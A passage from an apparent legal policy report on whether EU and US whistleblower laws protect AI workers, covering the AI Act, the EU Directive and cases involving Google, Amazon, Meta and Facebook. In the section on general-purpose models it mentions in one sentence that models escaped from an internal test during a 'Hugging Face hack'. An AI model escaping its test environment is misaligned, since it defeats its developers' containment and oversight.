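The equality directives' own retaliation rules partly fill this gap. Tine Vandenbon, a shop manager in Belgium, told her employer that it was illegal to reject an applicant for being pregnant, and the company later dismissed her. Belgian law protected only formal witnesses, but in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the sex equality directive also protects employees who support a victim informally. An employee who objects that a recruitment tool marks down women could make the same argument. Her case would be less certain than Vandenbon's, because Vandenbon was defending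 a particular applicant, and it would be weaker still if the tool's customers, rather than her employer, were rejecting people.

### Belief, recipients and remedies

The Directive protects more kinds of people than any American law discussed so far. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former staff, people working for contractors and suppliers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report, and anyone at work who helped to make it.

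To be protected, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Unlike some American courts, the Directive therefore allows for a reasonable mistake about what the law covers. This is valuable because the list of covered laws is complicated.

A worker can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Member states are supposed to encourage internal reports where these would work and carry no risk of retaliation, but she doesn't have to tell her supervisor first, which New York law usually requires. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Authorities must also give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

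A worker can also go to the press if she reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work. American statutes give private-sector workers almost nothing comparable. In their guide to the Directive for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Koivula and Koch warn that EU member states have often added restrictions that make public disclosure a last resort.

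Even these rules would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, because a private evaluator is neither a public authority nor the press. The Directive lets a company hire an outside body to run its reporting channel, but METR was there to investigate an incident, not to take reports from staff.

In court, the worker must show that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on justified grounds. This is easier for the worker than under SB 53, where she must first show that the report contributed to her punishment.

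No contract can waive these rights. A worker who reports a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms could not have stopped a former employee in Europe from reporting a breach of data protection law, but they might still have kept her from disclosing a risk that broke no law.

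### Article 87

The AI Act's whistleblower rule is a single sentence, which says that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (*Article 87*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The rule took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. The Act's first prohibitions had already been in force for 18 months, but during that time the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of them (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

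The sentence leaves a legal doubt because the Union did not add the AI Act to the Directive's annex, as it did with the Digital Markets Act and its regulation on crypto-assets when it passed them. Some national statutes contain their own lists of laws, and lists that have not been updated may not mention the AI Act.

An employer in such a state could argue that a directive creates duties for governments, not for private companies, and that Article 87 cannot change that. The worker could answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds companies directly, and that national courts must interpret their own law to fit EU law as far as its wording allows. The worker has the better argument, since Article 87 would otherwise have very little effect. But the point is unsettled, and a worker who relies on this argument risks dismissal.

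The record on the original Directive gives some reason for caution. In March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million, and four other states smaller sums, for passing their statutes late. Koivula and Koch write that every state had passed a law by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission report had found problems in several of these laws, including in the subjects they covered. When they wrote their guide, before Article 87 took effect, Ireland had not named an official to receive disclosures about AI.

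The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive has covered the AI Act all along because the Act is a product safety law. This would help workers whose national list includes product safety. The argument is not strong, though, because the annex defines product safety by pointing to particular laws, most of them older than the AI Act, and the Commission took the view that protection began in August 2026. A cautious worker would cite the AI Act together with another law already on her country's list, if the facts allow it.

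### Practices the AI Act already forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and most of these bans protect people's rights, not their physical safety. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the current list. Among other things, companies and public bodies may not:

- score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
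- build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to deduce someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

A worker who reports one of these practices doesn't have to show that it harmed anyone. If a call centre installs software that judges from employees' voices whether they are angry, a technician there can report it even if nobody has lost a bonus over it. The danger clause of California's SB 53 would not cover her report.

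Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need approval from a judge or independent authority first. They must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. An engineer at a company that supplies such a system could report a police force that skipped these steps.

The harmful chatbot is a harder case. Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm. If a company designed its chatbot to feign distress whenever a user tried to leave, and knew that users were harming themselves, an employee would have a good case that the company had breached this ban. But if the company's training had merely made the chatbot too ready to agree with deluded users, the company could deny any manipulative purpose. The employee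 would then need to rely on another provision, such as the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

The newest bans, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" systems, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the bans if it sells a system for either purpose. It also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification.

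The second rule gives people who work on ordinary image generators something to report. An engineer might discover that a short prompt undresses people in uploaded photographs, and that managers shelved a filter that would stop this because it also blocks swimwear adverts. She can report the breach before any victim has complained. An advertising agency that uses the same generator for lawful adverts does not breach the rule, but its employees can report the generator's maker, because they deal with its product through their work and the Directive covers breaches at other organisations.

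### Duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which are large models that companies build into many different products. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

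Under the AI Act, a model normally counts as one of the most advanced if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the European rules cover more companies.

The safety tester in the biological weapons example can rely on these duties. European law has no danger clause, but a developer that releases a model without addressing a serious risk it knows about has probably broken its duty to mitigate that risk. She could report that violation without having to show that more than 50 people might die. If the danger were imminent, she could also go to the newspapers.

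Bias fits the Act's definition of systemic risk less well. The definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights, which makes it much wider than anything in SB 53. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and quite simple models discriminate too. A developer could argue that its model's preference for male applicants is an ordinary defect, not a systemic risk. An employee would have more success reporting that the company had never looked at risks to fundamental rights, or that it had misdescribed its training data.

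The original text of the Act, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, also excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This affects cases like the Hugging Face hack, in which the models escaped from an internal test. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental escape hardly fits.

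A tester worried about a model her company will release next week is in a better position, because she can report a breach that is very likely to happen.

### The duties that the Digital Omnibus delayed

The AI Act's most important rules on bias concern high-risk AI systems, which are either built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Three of these rules matter most to someone reporting an abuse of rights.

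Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it properly, and organisations that use it must assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. Some users must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer with a recruitment tool doesn't have to make this assessment.

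At present, a worker who reports a biased model usually needs reason to think that it discriminates unlawfully. Once these rules apply, she can report that the company never checked the model for bias, as Colorado's original AI law would have allowed.

All three were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 87. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Workers therefore gained protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act before its main duties on bias took effect.

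| AI Act duty | Applies from | Can a worker report a breach in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Most Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for older models) | Yes, for newer models |
| Ban on nudification and child abuse systems | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk duties for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
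| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Omnibus exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their developers make significant changes to the design. A system qualifies if its developer has lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model by then. Systems for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but a private recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could keep it indefinitely.

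This will probably produce disputes for whistleblowers. Software changes constantly, and an engineer may think a retrained model is a new design while her employer calls it an update. She would need only reasonable grounds for her view. A company might also sell a single unfinished copy to a friendly customer in November 2027 just to secure the exemption. An employee could report that sale as defeating the purpose of the rules, though the company would reply that it had met the cut-off date the legislature chose.

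The Omnibus did make it easier to find bias now. Companies were often afraid to test for racial bias because data protection law restricts the use of data about race. The Omnibus allows developers and users of any AI system to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. Employers can therefore no longer easily claim that the law prevents them from testing. However, the Omnibus doesn't oblige them to test, so employees can't report them under the AI Act for choosing not to.

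### A biased recruitment tool in December 2026

Jonas works in Berlin for a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. He tests the software with pairs of CVs that differ only in surname and finds that it ranks those with Turkish surnames about 15 places lower in a field of 100. Several large customers automatically reject everyone in the bottom half. Jonas tells his manager, who tells him to drop it, and he considers going to the authorities.

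The AI Act gives him little to report. The high-risk duties do not apply for another year, so his company has not broken them, and he can hardly claim that a breach is very likely when the company has a year to fix the problem. He could rely on Article 5 only if the software did something the article bans. If it also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, he could report that today, since the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

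German whistleblower law probably doesn't cover the discrimination either. An engineer doing the same job in Paris or Dublin could simply report it.

Data protection law is his best route, because both the Directive's annex and Germany's statute cover the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not ensured that the algorithms rating its riders were accurate and fair. A ranking that penalises people for their surnames is open to the same criticism.

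The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, the ranking is probably an automated decision for customers who reject applicants because of it. Those customers should also have carried out a data protection impact assessment. If Jonas learned through his work that they have not, he can report them as well as his own employer.

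His choice of words could matter a lot. If he writes only that the software is racist, his employer can argue that he reported something outside the German statute. If he adds that customers reject thousands of people without any human review or impact assessment, he has described breaches of a listed law. The Federal Office of Justice runs Germany's main external reporting office, which can pass his report to the right authority.

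Consumer law is of limited help to him. The annex includes the directive on unfair commercial practices, which forbids misleading consumers, but his company sells to employers. The annex does not include the directive on misleading advertising between businesses, so he could not rely on it to report a brochure that misleadingly promises "bias-free hiring". He could use consumer law if the company also sold a service to jobseekers and misled them about how it worked.

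A lender's biased model is easier to report than a recruiter's. The annex includes the EU's 2008 directive on consumer credit, and references to that directive now count as references to its replacement, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The new directive forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex and disability. If Ruth, who tested a credit model for an American lender, worked in Europe, she should therefore be able to report the discrimination itself. Jonas can't, because the annex leaves out the directive that contains the EU's general ban on racial discrimination in hiring.

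### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises on the channel's policies, calls it the first in the world dedicated to AI. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that anyone with a professional connection to a relevant company can report anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

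According to Pingen, the Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative adds that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

The channel takes reports of prohibited practices, missing transparency, and breaches of the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank. The Office has limited authority over AI systems, as opposed to models. Since the Omnibus, it alone supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and the courts. It also supervises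 systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

Jonas's company built its software on another firm's model, so a German authority would supervise it. The AI Office would be responsible if OpenAI sold the same software using its own model, or if the ranking were part of LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. People at companies the AI Office doesn't supervise can still use its channel, since the Office says it will refer cases outside its remit to national bodies.

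The European Commission has a separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* for anyone else who thinks a system under the Office's supervision breaks the Act, such as a rejected applicant or a campaign group. It doesn't accept anonymous complaints, or complaints about breaches of other EU or national laws. A worker who used it by mistake would give up her anonymity, the main benefit of the whistleblower tool.

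Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool existed, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. The Directive's text suggests that the difference is small, because it protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national ones. The greater risk is that a worker could accept the Office's invitation to report and find that the law doesn't cover her, as could happen with the New York attorney general's alert. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Office welcomes information about any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, as well as breaches of the Act, but the Directive protects only reports of breaches.

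Staff outside Europe can also use the tool, but European protection against retaliation covers only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. A Californian who reported a breach of the AI Act wouldn't get much help at home either, since section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal, state and local law. Anonymity would probably be her only real safeguard, unless the company had also misled its investors, in which case she could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

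The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on how many people have used it or on the outcomes of their reports. Under the Directive, member states must send the Commission yearly numbers of reports and investigations if they have them, but this rule doesn't apply to the Union's own offices.

### National security

The Directive leaves national security to the member states. It doesn't cover breaches of procurement rules that involve defence or security, unless EU law specifically regulates them, and it doesn't override national rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality. The AI Act excludes systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who believes that such a system misidentifies civilians as targets therefore has no breach of the AI Act to report, and national secrecy law may make it a crime for her to tell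 anyone outside the approved channels.

The AI Act does apply to police and border work. The engineer who supplies live face recognition could report that a police force used it at a demonstration without a judge's approval. But if the only proof is in a classified log, the Directive would not protect her from prosecution for handing it over.

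## Would these laws have protected workers who spoke up about biased systems?

The best-known disclosures about biased AI came before any legislature had written a whistleblower rule for AI companies. Testing today's laws on them means assuming that each employee made her disclosure now, that the law covered her company, and that the company punished her for it. Even if Congress had also passed S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, some of these workers would still lose because of what they disclosed, and others because of whom they told. A law that covered more subjects would help only the first group.

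### Gebru's paper and her email

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. That autumn they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Bender shared a draft with journalists, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises it. Gebru and her colleagues warned that training the models uses a lot of electricity, that text collected from the internet teaches them racist and sexist language, that companies neglect other lines of research, and that fluent machine text can mislead people. They also argued that developers were using datasets too large to document, which made biases hard to find.

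Google told Gebru to retract the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. About a week before her holiday, a senior manager ordered the retraction, and nobody would tell her who had objected. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

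Gebru then sent two emails. In one, according to Dean, she asked for the names and exact comments of everyone consulted about the paper, and said she would otherwise agree a date to leave. The other went to an internal mailing list for women in her division and their allies. In it she complained of harassment, wrote that women made up only about 14 percent of the year's hires, and accused Google of silencing marginalised people. She advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity and to think about outside pressure, such as from Congress.

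Google cut off Gebru's account and said it had accepted her resignation, but she said Google had fired her. The company reportedly also called her email to a mailing list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

None of the four laws would have protected her over the paper. A language model that picks up sexist phrases is not illegal in itself, so section 1102.5 would not apply. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks and breaches of its own rules, and an ethics researcher would also struggle to show that she was a covered employee. S. 1792 covers some dangers that break no law, but only "substantial and specific" ones, and the paper was about a whole class of models.

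European law comes closest to protecting these workers. If Gebru had evidence today that Google could not say what was in its training data, she could report a breach of the AI Act's documentation duties. But her report would have to be about Google's own model, and she would have to send it to an authority. Presenting a paper at a conference is a public disclosure, which the Directive protects only in limited circumstances.

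Research criticism can be protected if it alleges a legal wrong. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher who disputed the company's published results on designing chips with AI, says in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages* (2023) that Google fired him for raising concerns about fraud. He had said he would take them to the chief executive and the board. His allegations fit section 1102.5 because fraud is illegal and he was complaining to people with authority over him. Gebru could have made the same claim only if she had thought Google was deceiving someone, such as customers or investors.

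Her email to the list is more likely to be protected than the paper. Title VII's opposition clause and California's discrimination law might both cover it. In *Yanowitz v L'Oreal* (2005), California's Supreme Court held that a worker need not use legal terms if the employer understands that she is objecting to discrimination. British law may be stricter. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Timnit Gebru, Google, and institutional discrimination in AI* (2021) concludes that general complaints about diversity or ethics would probably fail there, because the worker must allege a breach of the Equality Act. An American court might also find her hiring figures too general, but probably not her complaint about harassment.

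Section 1102.5 is less certain to cover the email, because most people on a mailing list are colleagues with no power to investigate. Dean wrote that hundreds of people had received it, so some of them probably had that power. If the email was protected, Google's criticism of it would help Gebru show that the email contributed to her departure. She would still need to persuade a court that she had not resigned.

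Read literally, S. 1792 covers harassment on a team that develops AI. Google could argue that Congress did not mean to turn every workplace dispute in an AI laboratory into an "AI violation", and a court might well agree. The EU Directive's minimum scope would not cover the email, because its annex omits equality law.

### Mitchell's search for evidence

Google cut off Mitchell's access to its network in January 2021 and said that its systems had acted automatically, according to Fortune (2021). A source told the news site Axios that she had been searching company email for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment. On Twitter, she had also criticised Google's treatment of Black women. Google fired her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes the company as saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including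 by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

The same day, Google told staff that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It did not release the findings but announced changes, including tying executives' pay to diversity and inclusion.

Section 1102.5 covers discrimination at work, so it would cover Mitchell's subject. But if the source was right and she was still gathering evidence, she had not yet reported anything. She would still have a claim if she could show that Google acted because it expected her to report. Google would answer that it acted because of the files. Courts hearing Title VII cases often weigh how a worker obtained documents, what they contained and whom she gave them to. Colleagues' private data in the files would count against Mitchell.

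S. 1792's "lawful act" wording raises the same difficulty. The EU Directive gives more protection to workers who gather evidence. A worker who reports a breach is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. But she has to make the report, so this rule does little for someone whose employer catches her while she is still searching. SB 53 would not apply, because discrimination against a colleague is not a catastrophic risk.

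Labour law would not have protected Gebru and Mitchell either. According to VentureBeat, on the day Google dismissed Gebru, the National Labor Relations Board accused the company of illegally spying on employees and firing some who were interested in forming a union. But Google described both women as managers, whom the National Labor Relations Act excludes.

In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) called whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless" because a company can easily retaliate and then deny it, especially when employment is at will. She said at the hearing that a whistleblower stands alone against a rich company whose lawyers will exploit the smallest mistake, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

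That is probably about right in practice, though too pessimistic about the law. California's burden of proof favours a worker who can show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, but she has to find a lawyer and wait for a trial to benefit from it. The company also has a strong defence if it finds that she really breached its security policy, even if it started looking only because she had spoken up.

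### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018 five people familiar with the project described a secret Amazon recruiting tool to Reuters. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team had been building the software, which gave job applicants one to five stars, since 2014. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

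The models had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for these terms but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon later disbanded the team. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the scores but had not relied on them alone, while Amazon said recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

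Amazon's specialists found the problem, and someone evidently told the company, since it tried to fix the models. Years later, insiders told Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin. He did not report that Amazon had punished anyone, but suppose it had fired one specialist for telling her manager and another for talking to Reuters.

If the specialist who told her manager had reasonable cause to believe that recruiters were using the scores, Section 1102.5 would protect her. A biased prototype that nobody uses probably breaks no discrimination law, because it rejects no one. The sources and Amazon disagree about whether recruiters used the tool, but her belief would not have to be correct. S. 1792 would protect her on the same condition. Amazon could not rely on the bill's exclusion for common commercial products, because it built the tool for itself. SB 53 would not cover her report.

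Her warning could also change the company's legal position. In *Dr. Timnit Gebru's Firing is a Flash Point*, the employment law firm King & Siegel thinks that if an employee had alerted Amazon and it had kept using the tool, one could argue that Amazon was recklessly condoning sex discrimination. The firm adds that failing to prevent discrimination is itself a violation in California.

This argument matters more now that federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact claims. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's enforcement plan still commits it to focusing on technology in hiring, but that the 2025 executive order makes unintentional discrimination difficult to pursue. Bias looks much less unintentional once managers have read a memo about it. The employer would still have a defence. King & Siegel's *Big Tech's Culture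 of Retaliation Can Be Illegal* accepts that criteria such as experience and college major are probably legitimate even when they correlate with sex.

In Europe, the specialist would rely mainly on data protection law. She might have a second breach to report, because Amazon trained the models on old job applications and the GDPR limits the use of personal data for new purposes. From December 2027, she could also report that nobody had checked ten years of mostly male CVs for bias.

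None of the three American laws would protect the specialist who spoke to Reuters. Section 1102.5 and S. 1792 would cover what she disclosed, but not disclosure to the press. The Directive would protect her only if she had first reported to an authority or had good reason not to, because Amazon had already dropped the project and she could not claim that it posed an imminent danger.

Title VII gives her an argument that the whistleblower laws do not, because its opposition clause doesn't limit whom she can complain to. In *Sumner v United States Postal Service* (1990), a federal appeals court counted critical letters to customers as protected opposition. Amazon's own hiring is an employment practice, so criticising it to a newspaper may also count as opposition. But courts require the manner of the opposition to be reasonable, and leaking confidential technical details might not be. Anonymity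 probably protected Dastin's sources better than any of these laws would have.

### Complaints at Intuit and Meta

Recent complaints to agencies and courts come mostly from workers whom a system judged, not from the people who built it. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado complained to the state's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Intuit, a financial software company. HR Dive reports that the complaint concerned a deaf, Indigenous customer service employee who applied for a promotion. She had to take an automated video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, the platform performs worse with deaf and non-white speakers, and Intuit refused her request for human captioning.

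Both companies rejected the allegations, and HireVue said the interview had not used its AI assessment. The investigations were still pending when Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, listed the case.

If Intuit had punished her for complaining, she would have had a strong claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects her directly. Section 1102.5 would also protect her if she worked in California, because she reported a suspected breach of law to government agencies. S. 1792 would cover her even though Intuit did not develop the software, provided she reasonably believed that AI was involved. In Europe she could report a breach of data protection law. SB 53 would not protect her.

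An engineer at HireVue who had seen such a gap in test results would have better evidence but a weaker claim under discrimination law, because he would have to rely on the unsettled argument that Title VII protects opposition to a customer's hiring practices. Section 1102.5 and S. 1792 would help him more, since neither requires his own employer to be the one breaking the law.

In a larger case, 26 anonymous current and former employees sued Meta in a federal court in California in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List*. Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. The employees allege that it chose whom to lay off with the help of AI systems that drew on keystroke monitoring, performance rankings and records of how much staff used AI tools. Someone on medical or parental leave produces little of this data, so the employees argue that the systems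 penalised leave, pregnancy and disability without any direct information about them. One scientist received her notice two days before her baby was due, after Meta had approved her maternity leave, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

The employees want the court to halt the layoffs while they take their claims to individual arbitration. As the title of BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026) suggests, they may struggle to show what role the software played. An insider who had worked on the scoring systems could help settle that question. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told California's civil rights agency that she suspected discrimination. It would probably not protect her if she gave records directly to the employees' lawyers, who are not on its list of recipients.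 Title VII protects people who assist in a Title VII proceeding, but a court might not treat a private arbitration as one.

She might also have a simpler breach to report. The employees allege that Meta failed to test its systems for bias as California and New York City rules require. If they are right, an engineer could report the missing test without showing that anybody suffered discrimination. But under California's rules, testing mainly serves as evidence for or against a discrimination claim, so skipping a test may not be a breach on its own.

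### An engineer's objection to military work

One claim against Google DeepMind concerns human rights but not bias. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), by Foxglove, a campaign group that backs technology workers, gives the account of an AI research engineer who alleges unlawful dismissal. The engineer had objected on internal forums, in emails and on flyers to Google's support for military forces in Gaza, and regarded the company as complicit in war crimes. Google sells cloud computing services to Israel's Ministry of Defence. The engineer also helped organise a petition asking Google to restore the ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025.

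Dropping a voluntary ban breaks no law. Luskin proposes protecting workers who report that their company ignored its own safety rules, but extending that protection to other company policies would not help the engineer, because Google changed its policy first. War crimes are illegal, but the engineer would need evidence linking Google's services to particular crimes. To use section 1102.5, the engineer would also have to name an American law that somebody broke. The AI Act does not cover systems that a state uses only for military purposes.

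British law fits this part of the claim better, because it protects reports of crimes and legal breaches wherever they happen. Even under British law, a worker would be much safer emailing a manager than handing out a flyer.

### What a longer list of subjects would change

In the table, "subject" means the law does not cover what the worker disclosed, and "recipient" means it does not cover the person or body she told.

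| Disclosure | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S. 1792 | EU Directive with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru's paper, if published | No: subject and recipient | No: subject and recipient | No: subject and recipient | No: subject and recipient |
| Gebru's email to the staff list | Possibly, if it reached someone with authority | No: subject | Doubtful: subject | No: subject, except in countries with wider laws |
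| Mitchell's reported search for evidence | Doubtful: no report yet | No: subject | Doubtful: no report yet | No: no report yet |
| Amazon specialist who told her manager | Yes, if she reasonably believed recruiters used the scores | No: subject | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, under data protection law |
| Amazon specialist who told Reuters | No: recipient | No: subject and recipient | No: recipient | Only in limited circumstances |
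| Intuit employee's complaint to agencies | Yes | No: subject | Yes, if she reasonably believed AI was involved | Yes, under data protection law |
| DeepMind engineer's objections | Doubtful: subject and recipient | No: subject and recipient | Doubtful: subject and recipient | No: subject |

Days before she left Google, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style rules to protect AI ethics researchers. Two weeks after she left, Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, told VentureBeat that existing law was "totally insufficient". She feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then stop them from speaking out.

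The Institute for the Future of Work proposed that Britain also protect workers who disclose that an employer is undermining equal opportunities or ignoring its own equality policies. That would cover much of Gebru's email but offer less protection for the paper, which was about a technology rather than how Google treated anyone.

A proposal in Mitchell's testimony fits the paper better. She wants companies to document the foreseeable harms of high-risk systems and show that the systems perform fairly for different groups. Workers could then report missing documentation to a government-supported body. The researcher could send that body the paper's complaint about undocumented training data, which would be close to a report of a breach.

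Neither proposal would protect a researcher who simply publishes. In March 2021 a group of Google employees wrote to state and national lawmakers asking for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers. According to VentureBeat, the letter also urged academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited and to decline sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers. For a paper like Gebru's, the requests to conferences may matter more than the one to lawmakers, because a whistleblower law can return a researcher to her job but does not require her employer to let her publish.

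## Would these laws have protected workers who spoke up about harmful products?

Discrimination is usually illegal, so someone who reports a biased system can often name a law it breaks. Many other harms are harder to match to a statute. A social network can leave teenagers feeling worse about their bodies, or an image generator can show children violent pictures, without the company clearly breaking any law. Whistleblowers and their lawyers have dealt with this mainly by reporting the company's statements about the harm and arguing that they misled someone. The cases below rest on the same assumptions as those of Gebru and Mitchell, including that the company punished the worker.

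### How Haugen turned a harm into a violation

Frances Haugen, a data scientist, secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. She gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, which CBS News published that October in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The complaints cover harm to teenagers, human trafficking, hate speech and ethnic violence, among other subjects. Each alleges that Facebook misled its investors, so none depends on showing that the harm itself was illegal.

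The complaint about teenagers, for example, alleged that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave misleading testimony when he told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe the platform harmed children. It cited earlier findings by Facebook's own researchers that 17 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made eating problems worse, and that it worsened body image for one girl in three.

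Haugen's lawyers also had to argue that the difference was "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. According to Just Security, they gave three reasons. Parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave, taking advertising revenue with them. Some people would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares, and others would avoid them for fear that regulators would act. The lawyers could then present a harm that no regulator was policing as a suspected breach of federal securities law.

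Whistleblower Network News traces the theory Haugen's lawyers used to other lawyers who had been helping whistleblowers file complaints about illegal content on social media since 2017. When Haugen filed two more complaints in 2022, about climate and Covid misinformation, legal experts called the approach "creative", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*.

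Facebook disputed the complaints. Instagram said that on 11 of the 12 problems its researchers asked about, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both sets of figures can be right, since a product may help many struggling teenagers and seriously harm a minority.

The dispute over hate speech was similar. Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removed some 94 percent of hate speech, while internal estimates put the share at 3 to 5 percent. The company's published figure was the share of removed hate speech that its software had found before any user complained. The SEC would have to decide whether describing an accurate number loosely had deceived anyone.

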